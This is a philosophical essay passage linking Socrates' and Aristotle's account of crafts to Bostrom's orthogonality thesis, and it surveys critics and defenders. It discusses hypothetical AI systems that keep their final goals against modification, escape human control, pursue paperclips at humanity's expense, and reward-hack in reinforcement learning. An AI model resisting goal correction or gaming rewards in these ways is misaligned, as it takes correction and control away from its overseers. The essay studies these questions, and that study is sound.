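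Nawar also doubts that only crafts are two-way in Aristotle's sense. People with only practical experience seem able to produce opposites too, though they should lack this ability if it comes from having an account of a subject, as Aristotle thinks. A countrywoman who has long picked mushrooms may be unable to explain why some are poisonous, but she can tell which ones are, and so could make either a safe soup or a poisonous one.

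The ability to refrain is important because people would still have it even if a craft had no bad use. If a doctor's remedies could cure any disease and could not hurt anyone, his medicine would favour health as completely as fire favours heat. But he could still choose whom to treat, whereas a fire warms whoever is near it. His medicine would not prevent him from curing his friends and leaving his enemies to die, which is very nearly what Polemarchus thought a just man does.

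## What the arguments show about intelligence and final goals

Medical knowledge doesn't settle what a doctor will do with it, and Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about intelligence in general.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." An agent at more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His deliberately odd examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

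"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom says in a note that he means which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. He doesn't say that every goal is equally likely, or that it would be easy to give an AI the goal one had in mind.

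In the reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* (last updated in 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak version, at least one possible mind design is an agent that pursues paperclips. On the strong version, such an agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at thinking about itself. Neither version covers goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

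### From craft to intelligence

Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The premises that Plato and Aristotle supply also make an argument for something like it:

1. A skill enables its owner to bring about either of two contrary results.
2. So when a skilled person brings about one of them, something other than the skill has selected it.
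3. So the skill doesn't determine what its owner aims at, and two people with the same skill can have opposite aims.
4. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is a skill or a collection of skills.
5. So two equally intelligent agents can have opposite aims.

The first step comes from Socrates and the second from Aristotle, who says that desire or choice selects between opposites. The fourth comes from Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

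By this argument, a craft can serve many more goals than the phrase "two contrary results" suggests. The physician who poisons his patient to inherit a house doesn't want the death for its own sake. Medicine can serve any goal that someone's health or illness would help bring about.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from what people could do for pay. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. In Socrates' terms, we already have the power to make paperclips, and the aliens' offer gives us the wish to. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would have to answer the same practical questions, so Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent is possible.

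But people who make paperclips for money want the money, and they keep their other concerns and ordinary judgement. To get from them to an agent that wants only paperclips, we have to take away those concerns and that judgement and assume that the skill survives. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the strong version would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect in its self-reflection that also made it less intelligent.

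### Where the argument from craft falls short

The people in Socrates' examples have familiar motives. A doctor may want to heal or to kill, and someone skilled at arithmetic may want to tell the truth or to cheat a customer. These examples don't show that anyone could want only to count sand. Bostrom's better reason for including such goals is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. This is more plausible for planning than it would be for medicine, because planning has no subject matter of its own. But that support comes from the nature of planning, and the examples of doctors and archers add little to it.

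Moving from one craft to intelligence as a whole is also risky. Something outside medicine decides how a doctor uses his skill, but this may itself be a piece of understanding, such as a statesman's judgment that poisoning the enemy's wells would bring some advantage. If intelligence includes every kind of understanding, only desire is left to decide how it is used. The argument then works only if desire is independent of understanding, which is close to what it was supposed to prove.

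Socrates thinks that desire depends on understanding, because people pursue whatever they believe to be good. Bostrom could accept much of this. A thief who gives up stealing because he learns that it makes him miserable has changed his plans but kept his final goal, which is to be happy. Socrates' claim is also about human nature, whereas Bostrom's is about all possible agents, most of which would be nothing like us. Socrates could therefore be right about every human being without ruling out an AI whose final goal is to count sand.

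The clause "if there be such a man" leaves a different gap, because Socrates may think that nobody can misuse knowledge of the good. If so, and if nobody could be highly intelligent without that knowledge, then Bostrom is wrong about highly intelligent agents. Bostrom answers that an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack some faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony then over slight pain on any other day. Bostrom allows that the man may be irrational, but doesn't think this makes him bad at planning.

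### Dual use

People call a technology "dual use" when different users can put it to good and harmful purposes. For example, an AI model that is good at finding security flaws in software could help a company repair its website or help a thief break into it.

Dual use is about whose purposes an ability can serve, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what a capable agent itself wants. Even if Bostrom were wrong and every highly intelligent agent were benevolent, a poisoner might still learn something from a new heart disease treatment that one of them published. A highly intelligent AI that ignored everyone and counted sand would be no use to anybody, but it would be a clear example of Bostrom's thesis.

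In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates mixes examples of tools with examples of agents. The rudder can illustrate only dual use, meaning that the same tool can serve good or bad ends. Orthogonality is the idea that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so only examples like the runner and the archer, who have purposes of their own, are relevant to it.

### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

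Some philosophers think that a really intelligent agent would question a goal like making paperclips. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept Bostrom's thesis if intelligence means only the ability to reach a given goal. They object to combining it with the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. They argue that this second claim is about general intelligence, the ability to outdo people at almost everything, and that an agent with general intelligence should also be able to ask whether its goals are worth having. They still think that AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

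They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what matters and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison describes two kinds of problem well, but it doesn't quite show what they need it to show. The general is still trying to win the war, a goal someone else has probably given her. The boy Clinias makes a similar point in the *Euthydemus* when he says generals hand over the cities they capture to statesmen.

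Müller and Cannon's other example is an enormously improved Go program. They say believers in the orthogonality thesis imagine that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but couldn't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all these thoughts without having to accept them, just as becoming more intelligent doesn't make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then it is false that some things are more important than winning. This assumes that the program can only measure importance by its own goal, which Müller and Cannon would deny. Häggström also replies that the program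 could agree that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering and still not care. This reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

Müller and Cannon also point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. This shows that some intelligent agents do so, but to refute the thesis they would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent does.

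Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a refutation would have to show that nobody could have, or learn, certain abilities without having certain final goals. Being good at moral reasoning is not enough, because a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to do what they recommended. In medicine, a critic would have to show that nobody could learn to heal without wanting patients to recover. The devoted doctor who turns poisoner seems to show that a person can at least keep the skill after losing that wish.

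Dung also has to explain why people revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. One of his suggestions is that our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This doesn't fit people very well. A hunger striker may be unable to stop feeling hungry, but eating is plainly not what she cares about most. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ here, is safer.

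### Why an agent might keep its goals

Defenders of the thesis often argue that an intelligent agent would have a reason not to change its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. An AI that wanted paperclips would likewise judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and would usually keep the old one.

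In exceptional cases, an AI can have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the one that wants paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy every paperclip it can find if the prisoner refuses, but will make and look after a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The prisoner changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

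*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) contains an objection to the general argument. An agent that has given up a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has. For example, a man who loses interest in climbing Everest isn't planning badly if he stays at home. This seems right about the man, but Gandhi has to decide about the pill while he still wants to prevent murders, and taking it wouldn't help him do that. Even if intelligent agents can drop their goals without making a mistake, it doesn't follow that they will adopt better ones.

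### Working out what one's goal is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that the programmers in the paperclip example could not specify in advance everything that counts as a paperclip. They would have to decide, for example, whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can ever use because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. So unless its goal was very simple, a superintelligence would have to work out for itself what the goal was.

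It is hard to see how an agent could learn to revise its final goal. If it revised the goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard would seem to have been its real goal all along. If it had no reason for the revision, it would not have learned anything. Petersen answers that people often clarify their final goals by making their aims and beliefs fit together better. Someone who wants to be happy has to decide what happiness consists in, and there may be no sharp line between deciding that and choosing a means to happiness.

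Petersen then argues from this kind of reasoning to ethics:

1. An agent whose aims fit together must treat the aims of its future self as continuous with its own.
2. A computer program can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants.
3. Looking back, there is likewise no sharp line between its earlier selves and the people who designed it.
4. So in working out its goal, it will take account of what its designers wanted, and then of what other people connected with them wanted.
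5. Trying to fit everyone's goals together is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

In support of the first step, Petersen returns to the man who ignores future Tuesdays. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who has the same indifference and books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's claim that such a person could be an excellent planner. But it depends on a goal that changes with the day of the week, and an agent that wants paperclips every day has no such conflict.

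The fourth step is the weakest. A woman who inherits her grandfather's bakery may understand why he opened it and still sell it to a bank. An AI could likewise understand its designers' purposes without sharing them. It could also make its aims consistent by ignoring everyone else's. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's objection, made against a related view, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to maximize suffering. Petersen hopes to answer it by appealing to what a superintelligence would believe about personal identity, but Caligula could presumably believe that he was not sharply distinct from other people and still torture them.

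Petersen thinks his conclusion has only about a 30 percent chance of being true. He also admits that it doesn't cover goals simple enough to program, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size. If a superintelligence could have a goal like that, Bostrom's thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible.

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and instead take part in practices such as mathematics or friendship. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing good mathematics, which is valuable both in itself and as a means to later theorems. Similarly, people who care about kindness try to promote it kindly. This view resembles Rachel Barney's account of crafts. If Grietzer is right, Bostrom's separate axis for final goals describes people rather badly.

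But Grietzer allows that agents that simply maximize something may be just as natural as agents devoted to practices, so the essay does not rule out an AI that wants paperclips. It is also unclear how much a practice restrains the people in it. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician that used up the Earth's resources for computing power would still be doing mathematics, and finds no easy answer.

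### Moral truths that would motivate anyone

Häggström accepts that the thesis would fail if there were objective moral truths, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his argument about keeping one's goals partly assumes that they don't all hold.

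This view is the closest of those discussed here to Socrates' idea of a knowledge that nobody can misuse. Philosophers disagree about its parts. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent favoured internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

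Dung argues that internalism would be little protection against a dangerous AI anyway. Suppose that an AI says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can say that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this changes only how we describe the AI, not how clever or dangerous it is. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about defining "intelligence" so that no agent bent on making paperclips could have it. Bostrom adds that even if moral beliefs can move people to act, an agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh them.

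*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a distinction similar to Aristotle's between cleverness and practical wisdom. It separates intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal efficiently, from the wisdom to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. It appeals to Bostrom, arguing that if intelligence implied wisdom, his orthogonality thesis would be false. That is correct, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence does imply wisdom, since they will reject the thesis.

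### Possible minds and likely ones

Other critics argue that a highly intelligent agent with terrible aims is unlikely, even if it is possible. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to what matters morally may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have certain deficits in thinking. If he is right, an AI would probably acquire moral abilities as it became highly intelligent. But Dung's distinction applies here too, because being able to recognize what matters morally is not the same as caring about it.

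*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) bases a similar doubt on biology. It argues that animals learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and a superintelligence that turned the Earth into paperclips would be highly unrealistic. Bostrom agrees about evolved creatures, and would expect even an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and its young, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. And the values that shape an intelligence aren't necessarily good ones. A fox's intelligence, for example, serves the needs of foxes at the expense of hens.

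*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. It also presents an argument that as AI systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations, they will less often carry the wrong goal into a new one. This argument is more relevant here, because moral understanding doesn't show what goals the models have. If the argument is correct, bad goals will become rarer in the systems people actually build.

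Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI system for certain results and it learns to earn more reward. Such a system can become extremely good at earning nearly any reward, including a pointless one. For example, some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing properly. Dung takes this as a reason to think goals and ability are independent in current systems. But moving in circles takes little general intelligence, and Dung leaves open whether an AI could learn to handle a wide range of real problems whatever its developers rewarded.

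Some positions fall between Bostrom's thesis and the view that all intelligent agents would end up with the same goal. Häggström credits one to Stuart Armstrong, who suggested thinking of an agent's final goal as something that may change over time until it settles. On Bostrom's view, the agent could settle on almost any goal, and if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone, it could settle on only one. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it could settle on. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong's defense of orthogonality for arguing only against the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, which is a stronger claim than a critic of orthogonality needs to make.

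A fairly weak version of the thesis may be enough for practical purposes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says, roughly, that training an AI to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. A doctor's training doesn't guarantee any particular intentions either, but a patient can also draw on how a great many other doctors have behaved.
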